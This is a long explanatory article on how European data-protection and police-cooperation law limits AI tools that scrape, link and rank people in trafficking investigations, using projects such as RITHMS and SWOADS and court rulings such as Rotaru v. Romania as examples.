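# How European data-protection and police-cooperation law limits AI analysis tools in trafficking investigations

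## What do these AI tools do, and which laws apply to them?

AI analysis tools for trafficking investigations gather records from many places, identify the people, companies and objects in them, connect these, and show investigators which connections look worth pursuing. The records can be news reports, marketplace listings, museum catalogues, company registers or police files. Some European police forces already use such tools, and research groups have built others with EU money. The examples below mostly concern cultural goods, such as stolen paintings, looted antiquities and rare books.

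Trafficking leaves traces in several countries. Disibio and Rapicavoli (2026), in the annual report of the Carabinieri art squad, Italy's police unit for cultural property, describe the trade as a pyramid with thieves and clandestine diggers at the base. Middlemen move the objects abroad. Sham sales or alterations involving restorers, dealers, auction houses and experts then give the objects a clean history before they reach rich collectors or major museums. Police in one country rarely see the whole chain, and many of the people along it have done nothing wrong.

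The EU has no single law for this software. The rules depend on who handles the data and why. A dealer's name can fall under one law while it appears on an auction site, another once police copy it, and a third when it reaches Europol, the EU agency that supports national police forces by exchanging and analysing information.

### Five steps, from collection to sharing

RITHMS (Research, Intelligence and Technology for Heritage and Market Security) is a useful guide to how these systems work because its makers have published a lot about it. The EU-funded project ran from October 2022 to September 2025, according to *Research, Intelligence and Technology for Heritage and Market Security*, the project page of VTT, a Finnish research partner. The Italian Institute of Technology led the project. Four police authorities, two border agencies and a police school took part, according to *AI strategy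 to fight trafficking of cultural heritage* on CORDIS, the EU's research portal.

The tools first collect material, often by scraping, the automated copying of web pages. The RITHMS project's first-year report, CORDIS's *Research, Intelligence and Technology for Heritage and Market Security*, lists the planned sources: existing open datasets, mobile-phone traffic data, reports from satellite images, and scrapers aimed at people and firms that deal in cultural objects. Some of the project's data is now public in RITHMS's *Replication Data* (2025), including the Romanian police's list of stolen goods, a Bosnian charity's database of missing art, and Romanian registers of heritage experts, who are in the data because of their profession. The dataset also includes 2,000 artificial phone records, which a partner generated from 300 real ones and tied to mobile-phone masts in areas with a history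 of looting.

An earlier EU project, SIGNIFICANCE, is an example of how these tools collect data from marketplaces. Malinverni, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *SIGNIFICANCE deep learning based platform to fight illicit trafficking of Cultural Heritage*, describe separate crawlers for each source, including eBay, Catawiki, Instagram and Facebook. The eBay crawler stores the price, the seller and the payment method. The Instagram crawler searches by hashtag and keeps the image, the description and information about the user. Each run fetches only items published since the last one, which avoids duplicates. Malinverni and colleagues state that the project anonymised personal information. Anonymisation may work for research, but a tool meant to lead police to a seller has to keep some way to identify that seller.

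The next step is extraction, in which software takes a catalogue line such as "sold by J. Weber, Munich, 1998" and marks J. Weber as a person, Munich as a place and 1998 as a date. Computer scientists call this named entity recognition. *Enriching Unstructured Cultural Heritage Data Using NLP*, a summary of a 2025 study by Sara Ferro and colleagues on the RITHMS team, explains how the team trained its models. Llama 3, a general language model, proposed labels for about 400 entries in each of three datasets, experts corrected the labels, and the team trained smaller models on the corrected text. Those models did best on ownership histories, which follow fixed conventions, and poorly on free-form descriptions of objects. They had trouble with some labels for places and artworks, and sometimes misclassified an entity when earlier processing had removed punctuation or a title. These mistakes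 carry over into every later step of the analysis.

Linking combines two operations that are easy to confuse. One is record linkage, which means deciding that entries in different datasets refer to the same person or object. The other connects two different people, for instance because both once owned the same statue. The result is a knowledge graph, which Traviglia compares to a big web joining pieces of knowledge in *Addressing the increasingly organised and criminal nature of offences in cultural goods*. Traviglia, who coordinated RITHMS, says its analysis covers "both criminal and non-criminal actors of the art market". The RITHMS team's graph holds more than 72,000 entities and 110,000 relationships.

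The sources for this web need not all be public. Salonen and Guarino (2024), in *Art crime does not pay*, propose a single graph that combines open and classified sources, in which a link between two people retains information from each source. European Institute's *RITHMS (Research, Intelligence and Technology for Heritage and Market Security)* (2022), the project page of a Bulgarian partner, describes a more modest arrangement in which the platform supplies findings from open material and police check them against what they already hold. The two designs combine public and police data at different points, which matters a good deal for the law.

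Ranking turns the web into a shortlist. Social network analysis, the method at the core of RITHMS, treats people as points and their relationships as lines, and then does arithmetic on the picture. One standard measure, degree, counts a person's direct connections. Another, betweenness, measures how often a person lies on the shortest route between two others. For a person v it is

b(v) = Σ σ(s,t | v) / σ(s,t)

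where the sum runs over every pair of other people s and t whom some route connects, σ(s,t) is the number of shortest routes between them, and σ(s,t | v) is the number of those routes that pass through v. A high score can mark a broker between looters and buyers. It can also mark a busy auctioneer, or an expert whom everyone consults. According to *Enriching Unstructured Cultural Heritage Data Using NLP*, the RITHMS graph helped the team detect influential actors and "previously overlooked figures connected to illicit trade", but the summary gives no count of how many of them investigators later confirmed as traffickers. Where the software scores people in this way, lawyers call it profiling: automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

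The last step is sharing, when an analyst passes the result to a colleague, a prosecutor, a foreign police force or Europol. CORDIS lists among RITHMS's objectives "decompartmentalising information" on trafficking among all those who work against it.

### Prototypes and tools in use

RITHMS is best treated as a prototype. The team built the platform and prepared pilots, but the partners' public summaries do not report its use in a live investigation. *Researching a Rigged Game* (Leeson, De Bernardin and colleagues, 2026) presents three case studies based on open sources and refers to the network's "potential" to reveal valuable information.

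The Carabinieri use SWOADS (Stolen Works Of Art Detection System) daily to compare images from the web and social media with a database of more than 1.3 million missing works. According to the Carabinieri TPC's own slide presentation, *Leonardo TPC*, the EU co-financed the system's development in a project that ran from April 2021 to June 2023 with a budget of about €5.1 million. Disibio and Rapicavoli report that the system located 175 objects in 2025 and that the unit recovered 51 of them. One was a seventeenth-century Saint Agnes on show at a Parma antiques fair, which thieves had taken from a church in Sulmona in 2004. The software found the match even though someone had replaced the saint's lamb with a parchment. The unit now plans a network called SWOADSnet, through which other police forces could use the system.

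SWOADS looks for objects, while RITHMS looks for networks of people. Searching for objects can also lead to people, since a stolen painting on a website has a seller. In 2025, the Carabinieri's web monitoring, of which SWOADS is one part, covered 718 sites and led the unit to report 169 people to the judicial authorities.

Analysts at a civil-society organisation in Geneva use an AI tool to find online wildlife adverts, under a project named ECO-SOLVE. According to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Crime Enforcement* (2026), the analysts enter species names, places and sales terms, a scraper collects matching pages, and a language model assesses whether each page is a wildlife advert. The system stores the relevant pages with a confidence score. Analysts then check the results, and their corrections refine the next search.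 The same publication describes AIDA, a Czech police AI assistant that works on interviews and bank data, mainly in cybercrime cases. The material these tools analyse can therefore come from inside the police as well as from the web.

INTERPOL's *Police 'hackathon' identifies sexual exploitation networks on content subscription sites* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which seven European countries looked for new leads on human trafficking. It does not establish that any of them has a standing AI tool for this purpose. Data from such sites can also reveal a person's sex life, and data that do so belong to the special categories that carry stricter rules.

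### Personal data, and who answers for them

EU law defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A name qualifies, and so does a seller's username if someone can trace it to a person. Information that is already public still counts. A photograph of a vase becomes personal data once a record ties the vase to its owner. The definition covers a company's directors but not the company itself. The general data-protection law also does not cover the dead, who include many of the past owners in a provenance record, though countries may make their own rules for them.

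A competent authority is a body that national law makes responsible for preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, usually a police force or a prosecutor's office. A university does not become a competent authority by building software for these bodies, nor does a charity by sending them tips.

The controller is the body that decides, alone or jointly with others, why and how data are processed, regardless of who owns the servers. It carries the main legal responsibility. If a police force decides what to collect and for which cases, and a software firm only runs the system on the force's instructions, the force is the controller and the firm is a processor. In a research consortium, the controller may be harder to identify because several partners can make those decisions together.

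### The legal regimes

Four sets of EU rules cover most of the pipeline.

| Law | Whom or what it governs | Where it comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Law Enforcement Directive (LED), Directive (EU) 2016/680 | Competent authorities when they act against crime | Police scrape listings, link them to files and rank people |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Regulation (EU) 2016/679 | Companies, charities, universities, and public bodies not acting for law-enforcement purposes | A marketplace keeps seller accounts; a university builds a dataset |
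| EUDPR, Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, together with the Europol Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2016/794 | Europol | Europol receives and analyses what national forces send |
| AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | The AI system, through duties on those who supply it and those who use it | The software itself, in addition to the data-protection rules |

All of these are in force, although some duties under the AI Act do not apply yet. The Europol reform of June 2026 is only a proposal.

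The governing law can change when a tool moves from research to police work, even if its code stays the same. The GDPR applies when a university scrapes auction sites to develop a method, but the LED applies when a police force runs the same scraper to find suspects. *Ethical and Legal Risks of Algorithmic and AI Tools* (García Adán and Fuentes-Loureiro, 2023), which discusses RITHMS, therefore calls for checks against data-protection law, procedural law and fundamental rights. Legal approval of the research project does not settle whether police may use the finished tool.

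The LED also differs from the other laws in the table because it is a directive. A regulation applies directly in every member state, in the same words, while a directive sets a result that each country must achieve through its own laws. Italy implemented the LED through a legislative decree in 2018, and Germany through part of its Federal Data Protection Act and separate police laws. Countries may also give people stronger protection than the LED requires. Italian and German officers who use identical software therefore work under different statutes. Some national differences remain even under regulations, because the GDPR leaves some choices to each country and much of criminal procedure is still national.

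### Intelligence and evidence

Intelligence is information that helps police decide where to look. An anonymous tip, for example, can be good intelligence even if it is worthless as evidence. Evidence is material that a party puts before a court to prove a fact, and national procedural law largely decides whether the court may admit it and how much weight it deserves.

Most output from these tools begins as intelligence. A match in SWOADS gives an officer reason to inspect a painting, but to prove theft, a prosecutor would want the original photograph, the theft report and probably an expert who has examined the canvas. *RITHMS*, a page by ESI Center, another Bulgarian partner, lists as an objective that the platform should serve as "a legitimate tool for court proceedings". Meeting that objective is much harder than producing intelligence, because a defendant can ask where each link came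 from and how the software produced it.

### The example investigation

This invented example helps show how the rules work together. Countries A, B, C and D are in the EU, and an art-crime unit in country A has a RITHMS-type tool.

A news report in country B names an antiquities dealer in connection with looted figurines. Online listings in country A offer similar figurines under a seller's username. A company record in country C links the seller to a second firm and names that firm's director. Police in country D hold a file on the director. The tool links the dealer to the seller, the seller to the firm, and the firm to its director, and places the seller near the top of its list.

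The newspaper, the marketplace and a private company-data provider would handle their records under the GDPR, with exemptions for journalism. The police in A and D each work under their own national version of the LED. If either force sends the chain to Europol, the EUDPR and the Europol Regulation apply to Europol's handling of it.

The chain depends on three judgments that could each be wrong: that similar figurines connect the seller to the dealer, that the person behind the username is the person in the company record, and that the director is the person in the police file. If each judgment independently has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The existence of a police file also doesn't prove much, since it might concern a burglary that the director reported as a victim.

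The ranking is just as fragile. Each person or firm in the chain could lie between three pairs of the others. The seller lies between two of those pairs (dealer and firm, and dealer and director), so the seller's betweenness score is two out of three. If the figurines turn out to be common souvenirs, the link between seller and dealer disappears and the seller's score drops to zero.

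## May police collect news reports and marketplace listings because they are public?

Police may often collect news reports and marketplace listings, but even though these are public, a law must cover the task and police must need the data for it. The conditions are stricter if a page reveals something about a person's health, religion or sex life.

### Reading a page and keeping a file

Police can make a reasonable case for more freedom to collect public material. Anyone may buy a newspaper or browse an auction site, and it would be strange if detectives had to know less about the antiquities trade than dealers do. Sellers address their listings to the public, which includes police officers. Listings can also disappear within days, so a unit that waits until it suspects a particular seller may find them gone.

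Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in its 2008 ruling on covert searches of computers that an authority does not interfere with anyone's rights merely by opening a website meant for everyone. But it can interfere with a person's rights if it deliberately gathers such information, stores it and perhaps evaluates it together with other data, and if this puts the person at particular risk. The authority then needs a statute that allows it to do so. AI tools for trafficking investigations routinely gather, store and evaluate information.

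The European Court of Human Rights had drawn a similar line eight years earlier, in *Case of Rotaru v. Romania* (2000). The court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and binds every EU country. Aurel Rotaru was a retired lawyer whom the communist authorities had imprisoned as a student. After the regime fell, he asked for the prison term to count towards his pension. The government answered with a letter in which the Romanian intelligence service described his studies and politics, and wrongly linked him to an extreme right-wing movement.

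The Romanian government argued that the information concerned his public life, and that he had given up his anonymity by engaging in politics. The court disagreed, holding that public information can belong to a person's private life once the authorities systematically collect it and store it in files. Romania broke the Convention because its law set no limits on what the service could record, about whom, in what circumstances or for how long, and provided no supervision.

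Rotaru's file was secret and some of it was fifty years old, so the judgment doesn't directly settle whether police may scrape this week's listings. The court has applied the same rule since, including in *Segerstedt-Wiberg and Others v Sweden* (2006), where some of the stored information was already public. It also takes account of context. *Personal data protection* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights' factsheet on its case law, quotes a judgment in which the court considers the nature of the records, how the authorities use them and what results they may obtain. A list of vase prices that police delete after a month is a minor matter, but a lasting file that joins a dealer's press coverage to their sales and associates is much closer to Rotaru's.

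In 2019, France's Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes, examined a law that lets tax and customs officials scrape online platforms. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire, Décision n° 2019-796 DC du 27 décembre 2019* (2019) explains that the law interfered with privacy even where users had published the data themselves. Officials could indiscriminately collect large volumes of data about many people, then combine them and look for correlations. The Council also accepted that such a system might discourage people from using the platforms, which affects freedom of expression. Software can build files that an officer reading listings by hand would not have time to compile, which is the best answer to the argument that police are only reading what everyone else can read.

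### A task, a law and a need

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), or LED, applies when police process personal data by automated means or keep them in a filing system. It does not cover a detective who reads a printed newspaper and records nothing, but it applies if the detective copies the article into a database.

Under Article 8 of the LED, processing is lawful only if a competent authority needs it for a task of preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, and only if EU or national law provides a basis for it. The national law must state at least the objectives of the processing, the data involved and the purposes. Officers must therefore find permission to scrape in their own country's police law or criminal procedure law, because the LED itself does not grant it.

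The directive's preamble asks for that law to be clear, precise and foreseeable to the people it affects. *Shadow evaluation report of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) implementation*, by Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, Le Querrec and colleagues, states that the European Commission considers it insufficient for a national law merely to repeat Article 8. It adds that the Commission has left open how much detail a police law needs. The study, which the campaign network European Digital Rights published in 2026, covers five countries and relies mostly on research from 2023 and 2024.

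Police can't rely on consent instead. The LED's preamble rules it out as a general basis for police processing because people can rarely refuse the police freely. Someone who lists a vase for sale also hasn't agreed to have their details put in a police file.

Even when police have permission to collect data, Article 4 requires them to collect it for specified purposes. "Combating trafficking" is too vague to determine which data a scraper may collect. A purpose such as finding the sellers of figurines stolen from a particular site lets officers check whether each search serves it. Police may later use the data to investigate another crime only if the law authorises that use and it is necessary and proportionate.

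The data must also be adequate, relevant and not excessive. A police unit with a marketplace crawler like SIGNIFICANCE's would need a reason to store each field, such as the payment method, and a stronger reason to keep records of a seller's unrelated sales, such as children's clothes. Article 5 also requires time limits for deleting the data or reviewing whether the unit still needs them.

The LED gives police somewhat more latitude than the GDPR gives companies. The GDPR limits data to what is "necessary", while the LED requires that data be "not excessive". Article 4 of the LED also omits transparency, which is one of the GDPR's basic principles, so police need not alert every seller they look at. But the controller must be able to demonstrate that it followed the Article 4 principles. Before running the scraper, the unit should therefore record why it chose each source and search term.

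### Who made the information public?

Article 10 adds a further test for special categories of data, which include data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. Police may process them only where strictly necessary and with appropriate safeguards. One of three grounds must also apply:

- EU or national law authorises the processing.
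- The processing protects someone's vital interests.
- The data are ones that the person they concern has "manifestly made public".

The third ground is narrow, although it seems suited to web scraping. The same phrase in the GDPR lifts the ban on processing sensitive data, but police who rely on it under the LED must also show strict necessity, provide safeguards and have the legal basis that Article 8 requires.

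The EU Court of Justice has interpreted the phrase "manifestly made public" in two cases about Facebook. Both concern the GDPR, so they guide how the LED is interpreted but do not settle it. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), the court held in 2023 that a person must have intended to make the information available to the general public and shown this by a clear act. Visiting a website or app that suggests sensitive information, such as a dating service, does not meet this test. Pressing a "like" or "share" button meets it only if the user has knowingly chosen settings that show the information to an unlimited number of people.

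In *Schrems v Meta* (case C-446/21), decided in 2024, the Austrian privacy campaigner Maximilian Schrems had mentioned being gay at a public panel discussion. The court accepted that this statement might have made the fact manifestly public, but left that for the Austrian courts to decide. It held that the statement did not allow Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation obtained from outside apps and websites. This suggests that a person's public disclosure of a sensitive fact does not entitle police to process all other data about it.

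These rulings make it hard for police to rely on this ground to collect news reports. If a newspaper reports that a suspected smuggler has an illness or belongs to a religious minority, the journalist has made that public, and the suspect may well have wanted it kept private. An interview could be different if the suspect chose to reveal such information, but the ground would cover only what the suspect disclosed.

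The ground for processing data that a person has manifestly made public matters only for special categories of data. Suspicion of a crime is not on the Article 10 list, so a report that a dealer is under investigation for selling looted figurines falls under the ordinary rules unless it also reveals special-category data. The same is true of most listings for antiquities, ivory or firearms. Drug cases are more likely to involve special categories, since a buyer who describes an addiction on an open forum reveals health data. The buyer may have manifestly made that data public, provided they knew anyone could read the forum.

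Human trafficking is the hardest case. An escort advert can reveal a person's sex life, and often includes a photograph and a telephone number. An independent adult who posts her own advert may have made this information public herself, but a person whose trafficker wrote and posted the advert has not. Police usually cannot tell from the advert who posted it, which is what they are trying to find out, so they cannot safely assume that the third ground applies.

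A national law can still authorise police to collect such adverts, and the vital-interests ground may apply when an advert suggests that someone is in danger. Both routes require strict necessity, which is hard to show when police collect every advert on a site.

### What strict necessity demands

The leading cases come from Bulgaria and concern fingerprints, photographs and DNA. Police had accused a person the court calls V.S. of taking part in a criminal organisation formed to commit tax offences. V.S. refused to provide the samples that Bulgarian law required for a police record, and the police asked a court to order their collection by force.

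In case C-205/21, the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the LED does not allow police to take such data systematically from everyone accused of an intentional offence subject to public prosecution, because an accusation alone does not make collection strictly necessary. The police must consider the gravity and circumstances of the offence, any links to other investigations, and whether a less intrusive measure would work. The same dispute returned to the court as case C-80/23, and in 2024 the court held that the police themselves must carry out and demonstrate this assessment before they collect the data, and cannot leave a judge to supply the reasons later.

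Both cases involved samples taken from a known person by compulsion, whereas scraping adverts involves no compulsion. The reasoning still applies, because Article 10 uses the same words for data on sex life as for DNA. Police who search escort adverts for a telephone number they have tied to a trafficking ring can explain why they need the results. If they copy every escort advert in the country to look for patterns, most of the people in the file will have no known connection to any crime, and the file will amount to a register of sex workers. A less intrusive version might first search for telephone numbers known from investigations, then store photographs and names only from the matching adverts. That would still process sensitive data, but about far fewer people and for a reason that police could state.

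Not all national courts have applied the test so strictly. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, accepted facial recognition on a police database of millions of images as strictly necessary because officers could not compare so many by hand. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues object that this confuses necessity with usefulness. They have a point, because larger databases are less practical to search by hand, so on this reasoning the scale of an intrusion would help to justify it. Photographs in adverts raise the same issue if software uses them to identify people. The AI Act separately bans untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases.

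### A French statute and broader police powers

The French scraping law, Article 154 of the Finance Act for 2020, is the most detailed example of how a legislature can authorise automated collection. It allowed automated collection from marketplaces and social networks as a three-year experiment, adding to the analysis tools French officials already had. The Assemblée nationale's law committee reported that the tax authority had mined official and external data, including open data, since 2013, and that customs had analysed electronic data since 2016.

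The law lists the offences that officials may look for, including undeclared business activity, illegal tobacco sales, smuggling, and laundering the proceeds of customs or drug offences. A customs officer could therefore use the system to look for smuggled goods, but human trafficking is not on the list, and the law does not give ordinary police forces this power.

As the Conseil constitutionnel read the 2019 text, officials could collect only content that anyone could see without a password or registration. The content also had to concern the person who had deliberately disclosed it. A seller's own listing would qualify, but another user's comment about the seller would not. Newspapers' own sites fall outside the scheme, since it covers only platforms that connect buyers and sellers or let people share content. The law also excludes facial recognition and sets deadlines for deletion:

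| What officials have collected | When they must delete it |
|---|---|
| Special-category data, or data clearly unrelated to the listed offences | Within 5 days, without using them for anything else |
| Other data that are unlikely to help establish an offence | Within 30 days |
| Data that may help establish an offence | Within one year |
| Data used in criminal, tax or customs proceedings | When the proceedings end |

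The Constitutional Council upheld most of the scheme because of these limits. It struck out one use, the search for people who had ignored a formal demand to file a tax return. The tax authority already knew about those people, so it had no need to scrape the web to find them. Police could face the same objection if they ran a mass search to learn something already in their files.

The Finance Act for 2024 later prolonged the experiment and extended it to content that visitors can see only after creating an account, removing a limit that the Council had relied on in 2019. This extension was also temporary, so French officials need to check that an authorisation covers the date on which they collect. Socialist deputies tabled an amendment in the Assemblée nationale that would give the CNIL, France's supervisory authority, two months to make recommendations before any collection could start.

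Hamburg, which like every German state is responsible for its own policing, takes a different approach. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues explain that Section 11 of its police data law, a general clause, covers processing that does not significantly affect people's rights, while more intrusive methods, such as dragnet searches and AI data mining, need a specific provision. Whether a method needs one depends on factors that the Federal Constitutional Court has developed, including how personal the data are and whether the people affected know about the processing.

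Under such a clause, an officer could probably look up one seller and save the page. A scraper that follows thousands of sellers for months without their knowledge would be much harder to justify, particularly if it feeds a system that ranks them. A general clause can apply to new websites without a new statute, but neither the officer nor the seller can tell from the text exactly where the power ends.

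Bulgaria's Interior Ministry law gives police more discretion, according to the same study, because it lets them process all necessary categories of data without defining them. In *Rotaru*, the European Court of Human Rights criticised Romania for a similar gap, but that case also involved secret files and a lack of supervision.

A trafficking unit could not use the French scheme unchanged. The scheme requires officials to discard sensitive data within five days, but in a sexual exploitation case those data may be the evidence of harm. It also excludes newspapers, which are often the first to name a dealer or describe a smuggling route. A trafficking law would have to allow more kinds of data, and would then need stronger limits on which cases justify collection and how long police may keep the results.

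### Errors in news reports

A marketplace listing is direct evidence of what someone offered for sale, but a news report is often a journalist's account of what somebody else alleged. Article 4 requires police to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data, and Article 7 requires them to distinguish facts from personal assessments as far as possible.

The news report in the example investigation only names the dealer in connection with looted figurines. Police may suspect the dealer of selling them, or the dealer may have reported them to the police or given the reporter an expert opinion. Extraction software that marks the dealer as a person and the figurines as looted can lose this distinction. Article 6 of the LED requires police to distinguish, as far as possible, between suspects, convicted people, victims and others, such as witnesses. Police cannot do this with a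 tool that stores only a link between "dealer" and "looted figurines".

The accuracy of a record also depends on its wording. "The dealer sold looted figurines" states an allegation as a fact. "A newspaper reported on 3 March that police were investigating whether the dealer had sold looted figurines" is accurate whatever the investigation finds. The LED's preamble takes a similar approach to statements in judicial proceedings, requiring an accurate record that the statement was made, not that the statement be true. This approach also suits news reports, provided that the date, the source and the word "investigating" stay attached to the dealer's name at every later step.

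Repetition can make a weak allegation look strong. If ten newspapers print the same agency story, a database may show ten reports about the dealer, although only one reporter spoke to a source. Police need to trace the stories back to that source before treating them as corroboration.

Reports also go out of date. Newspapers tend to give an arrest more space than the later decision to drop the case. A crawler that fetches only newly published items, as SIGNIFICANCE's did for listings, could miss a correction that a newspaper adds to an old page. Publishers sometimes remove names. In *Hurbain v Belgium* (2023), the Strasbourg court upheld an order that the newspaper *Le Soir* anonymise an online article from 1994 about a driver who had caused a fatal accident and had since been rehabilitated. A police copy from before such a change would still contain the name. To keep its data accurate, a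 unit would have to revisit the pages it relies on, or at least check them before acting.

Mistaken identity can be the most damaging error, and it happened to Rotaru. The intelligence service had found an "Aurel Rotaru" in a 1937 list of members of the extreme right-wing movement. That man was a science student, while the applicant had studied law and was about sixteen when the security office drew up the list. A Romanian court recognised in 1994 that the claim that he had belonged to the movement was false, but gave him no remedy because the service had merely inherited the archive. The service admitted its mistake in 1997, more than six years after sending the letter. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had also denied him an effective remedy.

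Article 7 of the Law Enforcement Directive (LED) requires police to check the quality of personal data, as far as practicable, before sharing them. Police must also add, as far as possible, the information that the receiving authority needs to judge how accurate, complete and current the data are. If they share a dealer's name and it turns out to belong to someone else, they must tell every recipient without delay.

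## When may official records and company data be added?

Anyone can read a marketplace listing, but outsiders cannot open the seller's bank records, private messages or criminal record. To add such records to an analysis tool, police need two permissions. The law must allow the holder to release the record, and it must allow the police to use it for the task they have in mind. The conditions depend on the type of record:

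| Record | Who holds it | Main law on release | What police normally need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company directors | Business registers | Company law, which makes the names public | The same legal basis and need as for any public source |
| Beneficial owners | National ownership registers | Anti-money-laundering law | A task for which that law gives them access |
| Convictions and court files | Criminal-records offices, courts, prosecutors | National law | A provision that opens the file to them for that purpose |
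| Customs declarations | Customs authorities | Union Customs Code and national law | A legal ground for lifting customs secrecy |
| Names of bank-account holders | National account registers | Directive (EU) 2019/1153 | A serious offence and a need in the particular case |
| Bank transactions | Banks | National criminal procedure | An order, often from a prosecutor or judge |
| Seller identity, messages and payments | Marketplaces and payment firms | GDPR and national criminal procedure | An order about a specific account, with stricter approval for messages |

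### Using police records for a new purpose

Police already hold some of the records they want to add, such as country D's file on the director in the example investigation. Under Article 4(2) of the LED, they may add that file to a new investigation only if the law authorises it and doing so is necessary and proportionate.

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) explained this rule in case C-180/21, *Inspektor v Inspektorata kam Visshia sadeben savet* (2022). After an incident in a Bulgarian bar in 2013, prosecutors treated one man as a victim. Five years later they charged everyone who had taken part, including him. He complained that they had prosecuted him using data collected from him as a victim.

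The court held that preventing, detecting, investigating and prosecuting crime are separate purposes. Data collected for an investigation must therefore pass the Article 4(2) test before being used in a prosecution, even within the same case. Investigators gather anything that might be relevant because they do not yet know what happened, while prosecutors need data that prove a particular charge. The man's earlier status as a victim did not rule out using his data for prosecution, and the court left it to the Bulgarian judges to apply the test.

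Article 4(2) also covers reusing data in a different case. The court pointed to the LED's preamble, which recognises that police need to link offences. If the director in the example once reported a burglary, police in country D could check whether the burglars took similar figurines, provided national law authorises the search. Copying the whole burglary file into the graph, including neighbours' statements, would be much harder to justify. Police would also need to keep the director marked as a victim unless they found serious grounds for suspicion.

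Article 9 of the LED also requires authorisation in law for uses outside law enforcement. The Bulgarian man had sued the state over the length of the proceedings, and a prosecutor defended the state against the claim using files opened after complaints about the man in 2016. The CJEU held that the GDPR governed this use because defending a damages claim is not fighting crime. By the same reasoning, a culture ministry that used a police ranking of dealers to decide on export licences would need legal authority and would have to follow the GDPR.

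### Company and ownership registers

Police in country A can look up the directors of a firm in country C as easily as anyone else. But a director may be acting on another person's behalf, so investigators often want to identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company.

A 2018 directive required EU countries to show details of companies' beneficial owners to any member of the public. The CJEU struck down that requirement in 2022 after two challenges from Luxembourg (joined cases C-37/20 and C-601/20). According to the CJEU's *Protection of personal data* (2024), a fact sheet on its case law, the entries let readers build a profile of a person's wealth and investments, and anyone could copy and spread the data once they were online. EU lawmakers had argued that it was difficult to define who had a legitimate interest in seeing the registers, but the court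 held that this difficulty did not justify opening them to everybody.

The judgment did not affect the authorities' own access to the data. The court also recognised that journalists and civil-society organisations working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the data.

Directive (EU) 2024/1640 has since set out who may see which company ownership data, and countries had until 10 July 2026 to put its access rules into national law. Police and other competent authorities get direct, immediate and free access. Journalists, charities and academics can apply for access if their work is connected with fighting money laundering or the crimes that generate the money, which include trafficking. Successful applicants can see the owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality and country of residence, and the nature and extent of the ownership. The body running the register normally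 has 12 working days to answer an application.

These rules complicate a shared research platform. A police partner can search the register directly, while a university partner has to apply and sees less. If the police loaded their results into a graph that the university could also search, they would be disclosing the data for research, and Article 9 would require a law that allows it. A commercial copy made while a register was open to everyone is no substitute, because the owner may have changed since then.

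### Convictions and court files

Police and prosecutors usually obtain conviction records and case files under national law, which may limit access by offence, purpose or age of the record. The LED's ban on excessive data still applies once they have the files. A smuggling conviction could be relevant to an investigation of a dealer's import business, but an old drink-driving conviction almost certainly isn't.

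Private parties have much narrower access to official records. Latvia required its road-safety authority to disclose drivers' penalty points to the public. In case C-439/19, *Latvijas Republikas Saeima* (2021), the CJEU held that the GDPR did not allow this because Latvia had not shown that disclosure was necessary for road safety. A data vendor would find it at least as hard to establish a right to records of all smuggling convictions.

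### Customs and bank data

A customs declaration can connect a named importer to a shipment, its stated value and its country of origin. Customs authorities handle these data under the GDPR when they collect duty, and under the LED when they investigate smuggling as competent authorities. The Union Customs Code binds them to professional secrecy, so they may disclose confidential information without the trader's permission only if the law requires or authorises it, or in connection with legal proceedings.

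Since June 2025, Regulation (EU) 2019/880 has required a licence to bring certain archaeological objects and pieces of monuments more than 250 years old into the EU. For some other old and valuable objects, the importer must sign a statement that they left their country of origin lawfully. Authorities may process the personal data in these import records only to protect heritage and prevent illicit trade in cultural goods. An investigator could use the records to trace figurines, but would need another legal basis to search them for drug smugglers.

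Directive (EU) 2021/555 requires each EU country to keep a computerised register of the firearms the directive covers and the people who supply and acquire them. The register helps police trace a gun that was once legal, but not one made in secret.

Directive (EU) 2019/1153 gives designated authorities direct access to national registers of bank account holders. The authorities may search these registers only for serious offences, which include trafficking in people, drugs, firearms, cultural goods and endangered species. Authorised staff must make each search case by case, so they can't copy the whole register into an analysis tool. The register shows who holds an account but not the payments through it. To get payment records, police usually need an order under national criminal procedure. EU lawmakers have also adopted a system for searching other countries' registers, but it need not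 operate until July 2029.

### Limits on bulk requests

Asking about one account at a time is slow, and it doesn't help police find sellers they don't already know about. The Latvian tax authority faced this problem with people who sold cars through a classifieds website. Barbey (2022), in *L’application du RGPD aux autorités fiscales*, explains that sellers gave the site details such as their name, telephone number, and the car's price and chassis number. The company once gave the authority access to these data, but later withdrew it and refused to restore it.

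The authority demanded either direct access or a new batch of data every month, relying on a statute that required advertising sites to supply information about taxpayers who used them. *Data-driven Public Administration and the GDPR* (Mikiver and Siitam, 2024) describes how it was looking for possible offenders among all the sellers, with no specific offence in mind.

The CJEU ruled on the tax authority's demand in 2022, in case C-175/20. The GDPR applied because the authority was not acting as a competent authority under the LED. The court accepted that an authority may demand data from a private company, and that a demand without an end date is not automatically unlawful. But the authority must need the data for a specific purpose, and may collect them for no longer than strictly necessary. It also may not collect personal data in a general and undifferentiated way, according to Horten's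 *EU judgment Tax authorities must comply with GDPR in connection with controls*, a law firm's note on the case.

A police demand would fall under the LED, but the CJEU has treated the LED's phrase "not excessive" as expressing the same principle of data minimisation. A request for accounts that offered a particular type of figurine in the three months after a museum theft has a clear purpose and limit. A monthly feed of everyone selling antiquities would need much stronger reasons, and police would have to explain why they could not narrow it by object, region or number of sales.

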